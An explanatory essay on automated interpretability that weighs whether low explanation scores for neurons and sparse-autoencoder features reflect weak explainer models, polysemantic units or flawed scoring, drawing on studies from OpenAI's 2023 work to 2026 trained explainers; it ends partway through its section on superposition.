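# Do low explanation scores reflect weak explainer models or uninterpretable units?

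## What an explanation score is, and how low the first scores were

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe, in ordinary words, what the internal parts of another language model respond to. An explanation score measures how accurately a model given only such a description can predict the part's activity on some text. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this method in *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) and applied it to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

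OpenAI automated the description of neurons because working out by hand what each one does, as researchers had until then, is impractical for networks with tens of billions of parameters. It hoped that automatic descriptions would eventually help reveal biased heuristics or deception that a model's outputs do not show. Most of the first descriptions scored poorly. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the low scores reflect the model that wrote the descriptions, the parts it had to describe or the scoring itself.

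### Neurons, superposition and sparse autoencoders

The subject model is the model under study. GPT-2 XL is a transformer, the standard design for language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector (a list of numbers) for each token through a stack of layers. Every layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. The MLP multiplies the vector by a matrix W₁, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number in the result, and then multiplies by a second matrix W₂.

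A neuron is one of the numbers in the middle of that computation. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines it as one column of W₁ together with the nonlinear function that follows. Its value on a token is its activation, and the survey counts the neuron as firing when that value is positive. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each. A neuron yields one number per token, so a 64-token excerpt becomes a row of 64 numbers. Both the description and the score are based on such rows.

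Many neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are called polysemantic. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) treated polysemanticity as a major obstacle to interpretability and proposed that superposition causes it. In superposition, a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap. For example, a layer with two neurons can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane. At least two of the three concepts must then involve both neurons. Reading off one concept also picks up interference from the others, at minus half their strength (the cosine of 120 degrees), but this seldom does harm if the concepts seldom occur together.

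A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated concepts, and superposition is one hypothesis about why this happens. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so polysemanticity alone is not evidence of it. Suppose that two neurons store only two concepts, whose directions are at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the neurons' axes. Both neurons then respond to both concepts, although the layer holds no more concepts than neurons and the concepts don't interfere with each other. The post also lists nonlinear representations, and compositional ones that contain no separate features, as possible causes.

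If concepts lie along directions and not along neurons, it makes sense to look for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that does this. Its encoder turns an activation vector x from the subject model into a much longer vector z, the sparse code, in which nearly every entry is zero. Its decoder tries to rebuild x from z:

z = f(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here f is a nonlinear function that keeps entries from going below zero. Training adjusts both halves together to make x̂ as close as possible to x, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of non-zero entries in z small. The rebuilt vector x̂ is then a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and each entry of z is the activation of one dictionary feature. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied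 SAEs in which fewer than 60 entries were active at a time; one of these SAEs had about 131,000 features. Researchers hope that a dictionary feature stands for one concept where a neuron stands for several.

A neuron, a dictionary feature, and any direction in activation space each have one activation per token, so the same procedure can describe and score all of them. "Unit" is the general term for any of the three.

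### How the score works

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 both as the explainer, which writes a description of a neuron, and as the scorer, which predicts the neuron's activity from that description. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023), which built on the published code, describes their set-up. Bills and colleagues ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts that contained its highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts as a list with one token and its activation per line, along with a few worked examples, and wrote a short phrase describing what the neuron fires on.

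Secondary accounts differ on some of these numbers. The course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024) gives the top five, as Lee and colleagues do, and explains that only these were used because more material did not significantly raise the score and material with lower activations reduced it. The explainer was therefore given the neuron's strongest activations and had little evidence about its weaker ones.

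In the next step, simulation, a second copy of GPT-4 (the simulator) gets the description and some excerpts that the explainer did not have, without any activations. It predicts how strongly the neuron fires on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The procedure calculates each prediction from the probabilities that the simulator assigns to the possible answers. Lee and colleagues could not get token probabilities from GPT-4, so they had to simulate with a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct.

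The score is the Pearson correlation between real and simulated activations. With aᵢ for the real activation on token i, sᵢ for the simulated one, and a bar for the average over all tokens, it is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A perfect match gives a score of 1, and predictions with no linear relation to the neuron's actual activations give 0. Because the score is a correlation, it depends on whether the predictions rise and fall with the activations. The simulator's scale of 0 to 10 therefore doesn't have to match the neuron's. Squaring the score gives the share of the variance in the neuron's activations that a straight-line fit to the predictions accounts for, which is about two thirds at a score of 0.8 and about 2 percent at 0.15.

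An explanation's score depends heavily on the excerpts chosen for the test. Neurons fire rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain almost no activity to predict. Bills and colleagues therefore reported a "top-and-random" score as well as a score on random text. According to *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), the top-and-random score uses five excerpts with top activations and five random ones. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for using it. A polysemantic neuron may have no simple description, and a test weighted towards its strongest activity shows how the method would do if polysemanticity were already solved. Top-and-random scores make explanations look better than random-only scores do, and most of the scores quoted from 2023 are top-and-random.

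Correlation was itself a stand-in for a more demanding test. In ablation scoring, one replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the subject model is running, and measures how far its predictions for the next token shift. Atkinson and Feucht give the formula, which comes to

ablation score = 1 − (shift with simulated activations) / (shift with the neuron's average activation)

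where the shift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard distance between two probability distributions, averaged over tokens and texts. A score of 1 means that the swap left the output unchanged. A score of 0 means that the description did no better than a constant. Ablation scoring is expensive, and Bills and colleagues found the correlation a reasonable proxy for it, so they mostly used the correlation. They also checked that people prefer the descriptions that score well, in case the explainer and simulator had found some way of passing information that makes no sense to a human reader.

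Simulation requires predicting a number for every token, which is slow and expensive when there are millions of units. Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that use yes-or-no judgements. They reasoned that a dictionary feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what there is to predict is whether it activates at all.

In detection, the scorer gets the description and a set of whole passages and judges which of them activate the unit, without having to identify the token responsible. EleutherAI, the research group behind the method, drew activating passages from across the range of activation strengths and mixed them with random passages that did not activate the unit. In fuzzing, certain tokens in the passages are marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. Fuzzing is closer to simulation than detection is, and Paulo and colleagues found that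 its results correlate most with simulation scores. Comparing detection and fuzzing scores can be informative because a description such as "the word 'stop'" may do well on fuzzing and badly on detection if the unit responds to that word only in certain contexts.

A convenient summary of such judgements is balanced accuracy, the average of two rates:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating items judged active + share of silent items judged silent)

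Plain accuracy would be misleading here. With five activating passages and twenty non-activating ones, a scorer that labels every passage as non-activating is right 80 percent of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

### Two different faults, one score

It is hard to tell from a single score what caused it, as an invented example with six tokens shows. In the example, a clean unit fires only on names of weekdays, but the explainer, working from a few excerpts, has described it too broadly as "words to do with time".

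| Token | The | last | Tuesday | lecture | ran | late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "words to do with time" | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

A mixed unit might fire on numbers, musical instruments and words for melting, while its description covers only the numbers.

| Token | Seven | violins | melted | on | the | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
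| Real activation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction from "numbers" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the weekday unit, the real activations average 1.33 and the predictions average 5. The numerator of the correlation is 40, and the two sums of squared deviations under the root are 53.3 and 150, whose product is 8,000. For the mixed unit, the averages are 4 and 1.67, the numerator is again 40, and the sums are 96 and 83.3, whose product is also 8,000. Both units therefore score 40/√8,000, or about 0.45.

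The two units need different remedies. The weekday unit needs only a better explainer, since the description "names of weekdays" scores 1. For the mixed unit, an explainer that may name only one trigger can score at most 0.45, however capable it is, because naming any of the three triggers gives the same score. That is the unit's ceiling, the highest score possible for a given unit, scorer and form of description. If the explainer may list three triggers, the ceiling rises to 1, even though the unit is just as mixed.

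Balanced accuracy separates the two cases a little. If each token is classified as active or silent, the weekday unit's description correctly identifies the one active token and three of the five silent ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.8. The mixed unit's description correctly identifies one of the three active tokens and all the silent ones, for 0.67. The separate rates for active and silent tokens show that the first description is too broad and the second too narrow. But these rates still measure the descriptions rather than the units. If the explainer had written "Tuesday" for the weekday unit, and the text had contained Tuesday and two other weekdays, the rates would have been the same as for the mixed unit.

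The simulator can also cause a score of 0.45 when nothing is wrong with the unit or the description. If it is given the correct phrase, "names of weekdays", but also marks "last" and "late", either by mistake or because it interprets the phrase too loosely, its predictions and score are the same as in the first table.

### The 2023 results

*Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* reports an average score of 0.15 across GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons. A typical description therefore accounted for very little of its neuron's behavior, even on a test that gave extra weight to the neuron's strongest activations. OpenAI acknowledges in its summary that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly.

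Lee and colleagues found similarly low scores when they repeated the exercise on a small scale. They drew ten neurons at random from each layer, had GPT-4 describe them with the original prompt, and found an average score of 0.12. They also drew neurons whose published scores were above 0.35, and these averaged only 0.23 in the repeat. Their simulator was weaker and their descriptions had not gone through OpenAI's extra rounds of refinement, which probably explains part of the drop. Selection may explain another part, since some neurons picked for high scores on ten excerpts will have scored high by chance.

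OpenAI counted "over 1,000" neurons with a score of at least 0.8, which means that, according to GPT-4, the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour. Later accounts, including Feldhus and Kopf's survey, give the figure as "only 1,000". Huang and colleagues, who sampled neurons from the published data, put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6 percent of all neurons. OpenAI added that most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, and that it had found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

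Atkinson and Feucht report that scores fall in deeper layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the thousand best-scoring neurons were mostly in the early layers. Early layers are close to the raw tokens, so a neuron there may simply respond to a particular word, which is easy to describe and simulate. The average score had already fallen to 0.147 by layer 10 of 48. OpenAI suspected that the method also did worse on larger subject models because later layers are harder to explain.

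People now most often quote a different figure, 1.7 percent. It returned to the news in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2023 paper and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that most neurons have one main meaning after all. The Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, reported that in 2023 Cammarata had interpreted only 1.7 percent of GPT-2 XL's neurons, but did not explain what counted as interpreting a neuron.

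The 1.7 percent figure fits a threshold of about 0.7. Atkinson and Feucht note that a top-and-random score of 0.718, the average for a set of directions that Bills and colleagues had optimised to be explainable, is better than the scores of roughly 98.5 percent of the neurons. About 1.5 percent of neurons therefore score above 0.718, and a slightly lower threshold of about 0.7 would include 1.7 percent, or some 5,200 neurons. At 0.7, a description accounts for about half of the variance in the neuron's activations on the test excerpts. The figure cannot be the share of neurons that reached 0.8, which is 0.6 percent, though the two are easy to confuse because Huang and colleagues give a figure of 1.7 thousand neurons.

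The 1.7 percent is best understood as the share of neurons whose GPT-4 description got a top-and-random simulation score above roughly 0.7. This is a pass rate on a prediction test that used one explainer, one simulator and ten excerpts per neuron. Nobody in 2023 had inspected all 307,200 neurons and found 98.3 percent of them uninterpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the 1.7 percent is not directly comparable to the 90 percent that Cammarata now estimates for a newer model.

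The researchers who produced these scores suggested more than one reason they were low. OpenAI expected descriptions to improve as models did, but also warned that some neurons may be highly polysemantic or may represent a single concept that people have no word for. Lee and colleagues attributed the poor results partly to neurons that have no simple function and partly to the method failing to detect functions that do exist. Three readings have grown out of such remarks, and they differ on which cause accounts for most of the low scores.

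On the explainer reading, most units have a describable role that the explainer missed, and scores will rise as explainers become more capable and get better evidence. Scores did rise somewhat in 2023 when OpenAI tried larger explainers. On the unit reading, scores are low because single neurons mix several concepts, which limits how well any description can score, and the solution is to describe something else, such as dictionary features or other directions. On the score reading, the score is a poor measure of understanding because the scorer, the choice of excerpts and the use of correlation can produce low scores for good descriptions and high scores for bad ones.

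## The case that explainers are too weak

Suppose two explainers describe the same unit, and one scorer tests both descriptions on the same excerpts. If the first description scores 0.2 and the second 0.6, the first score is low because of the explainer, since the unit is the same. On the view that explainers are too weak, most of the low scores from 2023 have this cause. Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main meaning would, if correct, fit this view.

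A subtraction makes the argument more exact:

score = ceiling − shortfall

The shortfall is the difference between the score of the explainer's description and the score of the best available description. If a new explainer raises a unit's score by 0.4, the old explainer had a shortfall of at least 0.4. A failure to raise the score proves much less, because the old explainer may already have written the best available description, or both explainers may fall short for the same reason, such as having read the same unrepresentative excerpts.

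Showing that explainers are too weak requires comparisons that change the explainer but keep the unit, the scorer and the test excerpts fixed. This rules out many comparisons, because researchers who build a better explainer often build a better scorer at the same time.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

Bills and colleagues varied the explainer in their original study, and the average score rose with the explainer's capability, though only slowly, according to Atkinson and Feucht. OpenAI also had people write descriptions, which were better than GPT-4's. If a person can describe a neuron better than GPT-4 did, GPT-4's score for that neuron was lower than it could have been. OpenAI saw this as room for improvement.

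Revising descriptions also raised scores. GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples to its own description, then rewrote the description based on the neuron's responses to them. The first description came from top-activating excerpts, which contain little evidence about when the neuron does not activate. If an explainer describes a weekday neuron as "words to do with time", a single test sentence containing the word "late" could show that the description is too broad.

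Revision gave GPT-4 more evidence without changing the model. An explainer can therefore be weak because the model lacks ability or because even a capable model has seen too little evidence about the unit, and these problems need different improvements.

### Transluce's descriptions of Llama's neurons

The largest later effort on neurons came from Transluce, an interpretability organisation. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Because a neuron in this model can have a large negative activation as well as a large positive one, they described each neuron pole (one sign of a neuron's activation) separately.

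They first ran a large collection of chat conversations and web pages through the model and kept the excerpts with the most extreme activations for each pole as its exemplars. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then read 10 to 20 exemplars, with the most active tokens in brackets, and wrote a description. It did this many times for each pole, with different exemplars and a different worked example in the prompt, to make the candidate descriptions diverse. They used a simulator to test every candidate on 25 new excerpts, 20 top-activating and five random, and kept the best. This is called best-of-k selection, where k is the number of candidates.

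One neuron in the last layer shows how much it can matter to choose the best of several descriptions. Its exemplars, which included a legal notice in capitals and passages in Russian and Italian, had no topic in common. Five candidate descriptions of its positive pole scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The lowest-scoring one mentioned technical information and official documentation, while the best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB". The explainer and simulator were the same for all five. With only one attempt, the procedure would probably have recorded this neuron as unexplained.

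The average score of the best candidate rose with the number of candidates, k, along a power law, with smaller and smaller gains. Choi and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, which made its ordinary attempts resemble its best earlier ones. The untuned model needed about 150 candidates to match what the tuned model achieved with 50. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on descriptions from the tuned GPT-4o-mini, and it scored slightly higher than the tuned GPT-4o-mini.

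The human comparison used the best-scoring of four experts, who was also an author of the paper, to describe 100 randomly sampled neurons. The expert saw the same exemplars as the automated explainer and could check drafts against the simulator. On fresh excerpts, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and the expert's 0.55, and the automated description was better for 75 of the 100 neurons. The tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote the automated descriptions, so the claim that an 8B explainer matches a human expert rests on the 8B model scoring slightly higher than GPT-4o-mini on other neurons. Part of the automated procedure's advantage came from choosing among 25 candidates per neuron, while the expert wrote only about three drafts, in under four minutes.

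The layout of the excerpts also affected scores. Choi and colleagues got lower scores with the 2023 format, which put one token and its activation on each line, than with whole passages and marked tokens. Layout may therefore explain some of the 2023 shortfall.

### Better writing or a better simulator

The average of 0.61 is about four times the 2023 average of 0.15, but much of the difference comes from the simulator. Choi and colleagues used a Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to predict real activations from descriptions. They then rescored the same descriptions with an ordinary Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, prompted the way Bills and colleagues had prompted GPT-4. The average for the automated descriptions dropped to 0.38, so the fine-tuned simulator accounts for 0.23 of the 0.61. The average for the expert's descriptions dropped to 0.34.

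A fine-tuned simulator may give fairer scores, since a prompted one can misapply a correct description. But its scores may also be too high. Choi and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can teach a simulator links between descriptions and activations that make no sense to a person. Their simulator had also learned from descriptions written by a similar explainer, so they ran the second test. The automated descriptions still led in that test, but by less, scoring better for 65 of the 100 neurons.

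Better-written explanations don't account for all of the remaining rise from 0.15 to 0.38 either. The two tests used different subject models, excerpt sources and simulators, and the later test had four top-activating excerpts for every random one, while the 2023 test had equal numbers. Describing each neuron's positive and negative activations separately also changed the unit being explained. One of Transluce's neurons responds to the Pacific Northwest at one sign and to mentions of the east at the other, so a description of the whole neuron would have to cover both. Any gain from splitting such neurons supports the view that low scores reflect uninterpretable units.

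The scores also remain moderate. A score of 0.38 corresponds to about 14 percent of the variance in a neuron's activations on excerpts chosen mostly for strong activity, and 0.61 to about 37 percent. Transluce's work shows that explainers can fall far short on particular neurons, but it provides no evidence that a typical neuron has a short description that predicts its activity almost perfectly.

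### Training on activation feedback

Transluce used scores to choose among finished descriptions. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used the subject model's activations to train an explainer for dictionary features. They started with a model from the same family as the subject model and taught it to imitate the automatically written feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website.

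The explainer then wrote several candidate descriptions for each feature in a new set. Another model wrote texts to fit each candidate, and the subject model processed the texts. A candidate's reward was the highest activation of the feature on any of its texts. For each feature, He and colleagues paired the best candidate with a near miss, normally the best of those with a clearly lower reward, and trained the explainer by direct preference optimisation. This method minimises

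loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

Here w is the better description and l is the worse one. π is the probability the explainer now assigns to a description, π₀ is the probability it assigned before the round of training, σ is the logistic function, and β is a constant that controls how far the explainer may move from its starting point. The loss falls as w becomes more likely relative to l. After the first round, the improved explainer wrote new candidate descriptions for a second round.

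For example, after imitation alone, the explainer described one feature of Llama-3.1-8B as "references to naval ships and their specifications", and none of the texts written from that description activated the feature strongly. After two rounds of feedback, the explainer described it as the building, commissioning and fate of ships, particularly those of the Royal Navy, and all of the texts written from the new description activated it strongly.

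The measure in this example is generative accuracy. A model writes sentences from the description, and the score is the percentage of them that activate the feature above a threshold, usually half of its highest activation in the exemplars. The table gives the results for one layer of each of three subject models. The same model did the evaluation throughout, so the scores can be used to compare explainers.

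| Explainer | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (Neuronpedia's default) | 21.0 | 33.9 | 37.6 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 54.5 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 55.7 | 44.4 |
| Explainer trained on feedback | 46.1 | 58.4 | 53.6 |

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the explainer nearly doubled the explanation score on Gemma-2-9B, so the default descriptions' low scores clearly reflected a weak explainer. The trained explainer beat the best prompted model on all six layers tested, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points.

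However, its reward closely resembles this test, since both depend on whether texts written from a description activate the feature. On a second measure, how accurately a description captures the inputs that activate the feature, it led the best prompted model by less than one point on two of the six layers and trailed it on one.

Generative accuracy can also be high when a description covers only part of what a unit responds to, which matters for the dispute with the unit reading. EleutherAI pointed out that a generator may write texts for only some of the situations in which a feature is active. For the invented unit that fires on numbers, musical instruments and words for melting, the description "numbers" would get a perfect generative accuracy score, because every sentence with a number in it activates the unit, even though its correlation score was only 0.45. A rise in generative accuracy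 therefore shows that descriptions have become more precise about at least one trigger, but not that they cover everything a mixed unit does.

### Explaining a feature from its direction

The explainer of He and colleagues reads no excerpts when it describes a feature. It receives the feature's decoder direction, meaning its direction in the sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, studied this kind of reading by itself. They add the direction to the explainer's internal activations while it processes a fixed prompt, after scaling it to the typical size of those activations:

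h′ = h + α × n × v/‖v‖

Here h is the explainer's activation vector at one position in the prompt, v is the decoder direction, n is the average length of the vectors at the positions involved, and α sets the injection strength. The layers above the injection point learn from Neuronpedia's labels to turn the altered activations into a description. The trained model can describe a new feature without a search through a large body of text for exemplars.

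Meng and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models of three sizes, each on 12,000 examples of features from its own layers. They then tested the models on 1,000 unseen features with strictly checked labels. For layers about a quarter of the way through each model, the 1-billion-parameter model agreed with the Neuronpedia label 14.6 percent of the time, the 4-billion model 35.2 percent and the 27-billion model 49.2 percent. With 48,000 training examples, the largest model reached 56.1 percent. Agreement was much lower in late layers.

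This result measures agreement with an earlier description, used as the label, so it is only weak evidence about explanation scores. A new description may disagree with the label because the label is wrong. The training and test sets also included only features whose exemplars shared a coherent pattern and whose labels fit that pattern. This filter removes many of the features for which it is disputed whether the explainer is weak or the unit is uninterpretable.

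In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for privileged access, the idea that a model trained to explain its own internals does so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. They trained several models to describe dictionary features of Llama-3.1-8B, inserting each feature's direction into the explainer's input as if it were a token. On 1,550 features held out of training, Llama-3.1-8B's descriptions had an average simulation score of 0.45, compared with 0.41 for Qwen3-8B, a model of similar size from a different family.

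A larger explainer did not make up for the difference. Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.40 when it had to learn from scratch how the smaller model's directions correspond to its own. It scored 0.45 when Li and colleagues first trained a linear map to align the two models' activations. The gaps were wider on whole activation vectors, which none of the explainers had been trained on. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.50 and Qwen3-8B 0.21, while Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.13 without the alignment and 0.34 with it.

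The earlier Llama-3-8B shared this advantage, explaining Llama-3.1-8B's features about as well as Llama-3.1-8B did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the two models' activations. They also found an advantage when a model predicted its own answers after an experimenter replaced some of its internal activations. Qwen3-8B predicted its own answers exactly in 64 percent of cases, while Llama-3.1-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's answers in 54 percent.

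The most direct evidence that explainers are too weak comes from comparing a trained explainer with the kind of labels it was trained on. Neuronpedia's labels for the held-out features scored 0.43, slightly below the explainer. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in the labels. Better descriptions than the published ones were therefore possible, though this explainer raised the average score by only about 0.02.

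### Agents that test their hypotheses

In 2023, OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher does. MAIA, an agent for interpreting vision models, was an early system of this kind. As Atkinson and Feucht describe it, GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, receives a set of tools and a question about a neuron. It can retrieve the images that activate the neuron most, generate new images from a text prompt, edit existing ones and record results. After each experiment, it decides what to try next. On artificial neurons with known labels, human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those of an older single-step method.

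*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces such an agent for dictionary features in language models. GPT-5 reads ten exemplars and proposes four hypotheses about what activates the feature. It writes a test sentence for each, which the subject model processes. GPT-5 then uses the feature's activation to decide whether to accept, reject or refine the hypothesis, or try another sentence. If it accepts several hypotheses, the final description can list more than one trigger.

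GPT-5, working in a single pass, described one Qwen3-4B feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the feature, and narrowed the description to "can't". The single-pass description was reasonable given the exemplars, and only an experiment could show that it was too broad.

The comparison is unusually well controlled because GPT-5 wrote both sets of descriptions from the same exemplars. Over 12 layers in three subject models, average generative accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, a simulation score on excerpts with high, medium and low activations, rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The predictive gain ranged from 0.02 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for GPT-OSS-20B.

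Han and colleagues tested only ten features per layer, so the results for single layers are rough. The agent's descriptions could also be longer and have several parts. This raises the highest score that mixed units can get, so some of the gain may come from the form of the description. Even so, GPT-5 could write better descriptions than its first attempts.

### The plateau

The main objection to blaming weak explainers for low scores is that larger explainers have stopped improving them. Paulo and colleagues had several explainers describe the same dictionary features. On fuzzing, where random descriptions scored 0.51, the median score was 0.70 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.76 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.75 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.75 for a human. Detection scores followed almost the same pattern. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters raised scores, but using a stronger model did not raise them further.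 If explainers had reached human level by 2024 and scores were still well short of perfect, weak explainers no longer seem to be the main problem.

One interpretation is that the explainers had already explained the units as well as they can be explained. Transluce's results offer some support, since the neurons that were hard for its automated explainer were also hard for its human expert. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) swapped the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini while keeping the scorer fixed. Stable differences between features accounted for 75 to 85 percent of the variance in detection scores but only 44 to 57 percent in simulation scores, so the explainer could account for more of the variance in simulation scores.

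Simulation, the more demanding test, also complicates the claim that scores have plateaued. The human descriptions in Paulo and colleagues' study had a median simulation score of 0.36, against 0.30 for Claude and 0.29 for Llama 3.1 70B, so Claude was at least 0.06 below the ceiling. Claude may also have been at a disadvantage because the researchers had not tuned their prompts for it.

The plateau could instead come from the scorer. If a scorer can't use the extra detail in a better description, that description won't score higher. Paulo and colleagues found that larger scorers gave the same descriptions higher scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) gives a reason for caution about fuzzing in particular, reporting that a rule that ignored the description outscored the language models on one set of stored tests.

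The table compares how changing the explainer and changing the scorer affect simulation scores. Scores are comparable only within a row, because the units and excerpts differ between studies.

| Study | What changed | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Explainer: Llama 3.1 8B to 70B | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Explainer: Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.30 |
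| Choi and colleagues | Explainer: human expert to tuned GPT-4o-mini, best of 25 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Li and colleagues | Explainer: Neuronpedia labels to trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Han and colleagues | Explainer: GPT-5 in one pass to GPT-5 as an agent | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Scorer: Llama 3.1 70B to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Choi and colleagues | Scorer: prompted Llama 70B to fine-tuned Llama 8B | 0.38 | 0.61 |

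Using Claude as the scorer raised the score more than using it as the explainer, and the largest change in the table came from a new simulator. No change of explainer added more than 0.07 on average. A rise in published scores from year to year is therefore weak evidence of better descriptions unless the scorer stayed the same.

A third interpretation is that all the explainers lacked the same evidence. Paulo and colleagues gave their explainers 40 excerpts of 32 tokens and expected this method to miss features that depend on longer passages. The median fuzzing score was 0.76 with 40 excerpts and 0.75 with 60, so more excerpts of the same kind did not help. The choice of excerpts mattered more. Explainers scored 0.73 when they saw only top-activating excerpts and 0.77 when they saw the whole range of activation strengths. EleutherAI had found earlier that extra information in the prompt,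 such as the words a feature makes more likely, brought no significant improvement and tended to make descriptions vaguer.

Those who blame weak explainers can reply that later explainers improved after the plateau. He and colleagues found a similar plateau among newer models, with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring within three percentage points of each other on five of the six layers. An explainer trained on activation feedback then beat both, and GPT-5 improved on its own descriptions once it could run experiments. If the prompted models had already reached the highest scores the units allow, neither improvement could have happened under the same scorer and the same rules about the form of descriptions.

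The reply is strongest against the claim that explainers had nothing left to gain. It explains the low scores of 2023 less well, because the newer systems describe dictionary features and their largest gains are in generative accuracy, which a description of one trigger can satisfy. For neurons, the best evidence is still from Transluce, whose tuned explainer averaged 0.38 under a prompted simulator with 25 attempts per neuron. The evidence also favours a narrower version of the weak-explainer view than OpenAI's 2023 forecast. Beyond about the level of Llama 3.1 70B, a more capable model reading the same excerpts has added little, while selection, feedback from the subject model and experiments have continued to help.

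## The case that the units are at fault

GPT-4 used the same procedure to describe GPT-2 XL's neurons, and its descriptions scored at least 0.8 for more than a thousand of them but were poor for most of the rest. If one explainer describes some units well and others badly, the difference must come from the units. On this view, most neurons have no short description that fits them, so a more capable explainer wouldn't find one either. Huang and colleagues found high error rates even in GPT-4's most confident descriptions and asked whether neurons are the best level of analysis.

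Uneven scores alone don't show that the low-scoring units are uninterpretable, because a unit can also score badly when its pattern is real but hard to spot. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a dictionary feature that fired on some strings of base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, but not on others, for no obvious reason. The strings it fired on turned out to encode readable text. An explainer that didn't decode them would have scored poorly on this feature, even though its role was clear. The case against neurons therefore needs a reason to expect that even the best explanations of them would score low, and experiments that change the units while keeping the explainer the same.

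### Three concepts in two neurons

Superposition provides a reason. Suppose that a layer has two neurons and the model needs to keep track of three things: numbers, musical instruments and words for melting. Neuron 1 can fire on numbers, neuron 2 on instruments, and both of them on words for melting. Let n₁ and n₂ be the two activations, and let f be the function that replaces negative values with zero. Three simple combinations of the neurons then recover the three concepts:

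| Token | n₁ | n₂ | f(n₁ − n₂) | f(n₂ − n₁) | f(n₁ + n₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A number | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| An instrument | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A word for melting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Anything else | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes such combinations. The scheme fails only when the model must represent a number and an instrument on the same token, because the result looks just like a word for melting.

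Now suppose that an explainer must name one trigger for each unit. Neuron 1 has two triggers, so the description "numbers" misses half of its activity, and so does "words for melting". If a neuron has k equally strong triggers that never coincide, and each occurs on a share p of tokens, the best one-trigger description has a correlation of

r = √[(1 − kp) / (k(1 − p))] ≈ 1/√k when the triggers are rare

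For neuron 1, this ceiling is about 0.71. The three recovered units in the table have one trigger each, and their ceiling is 1.

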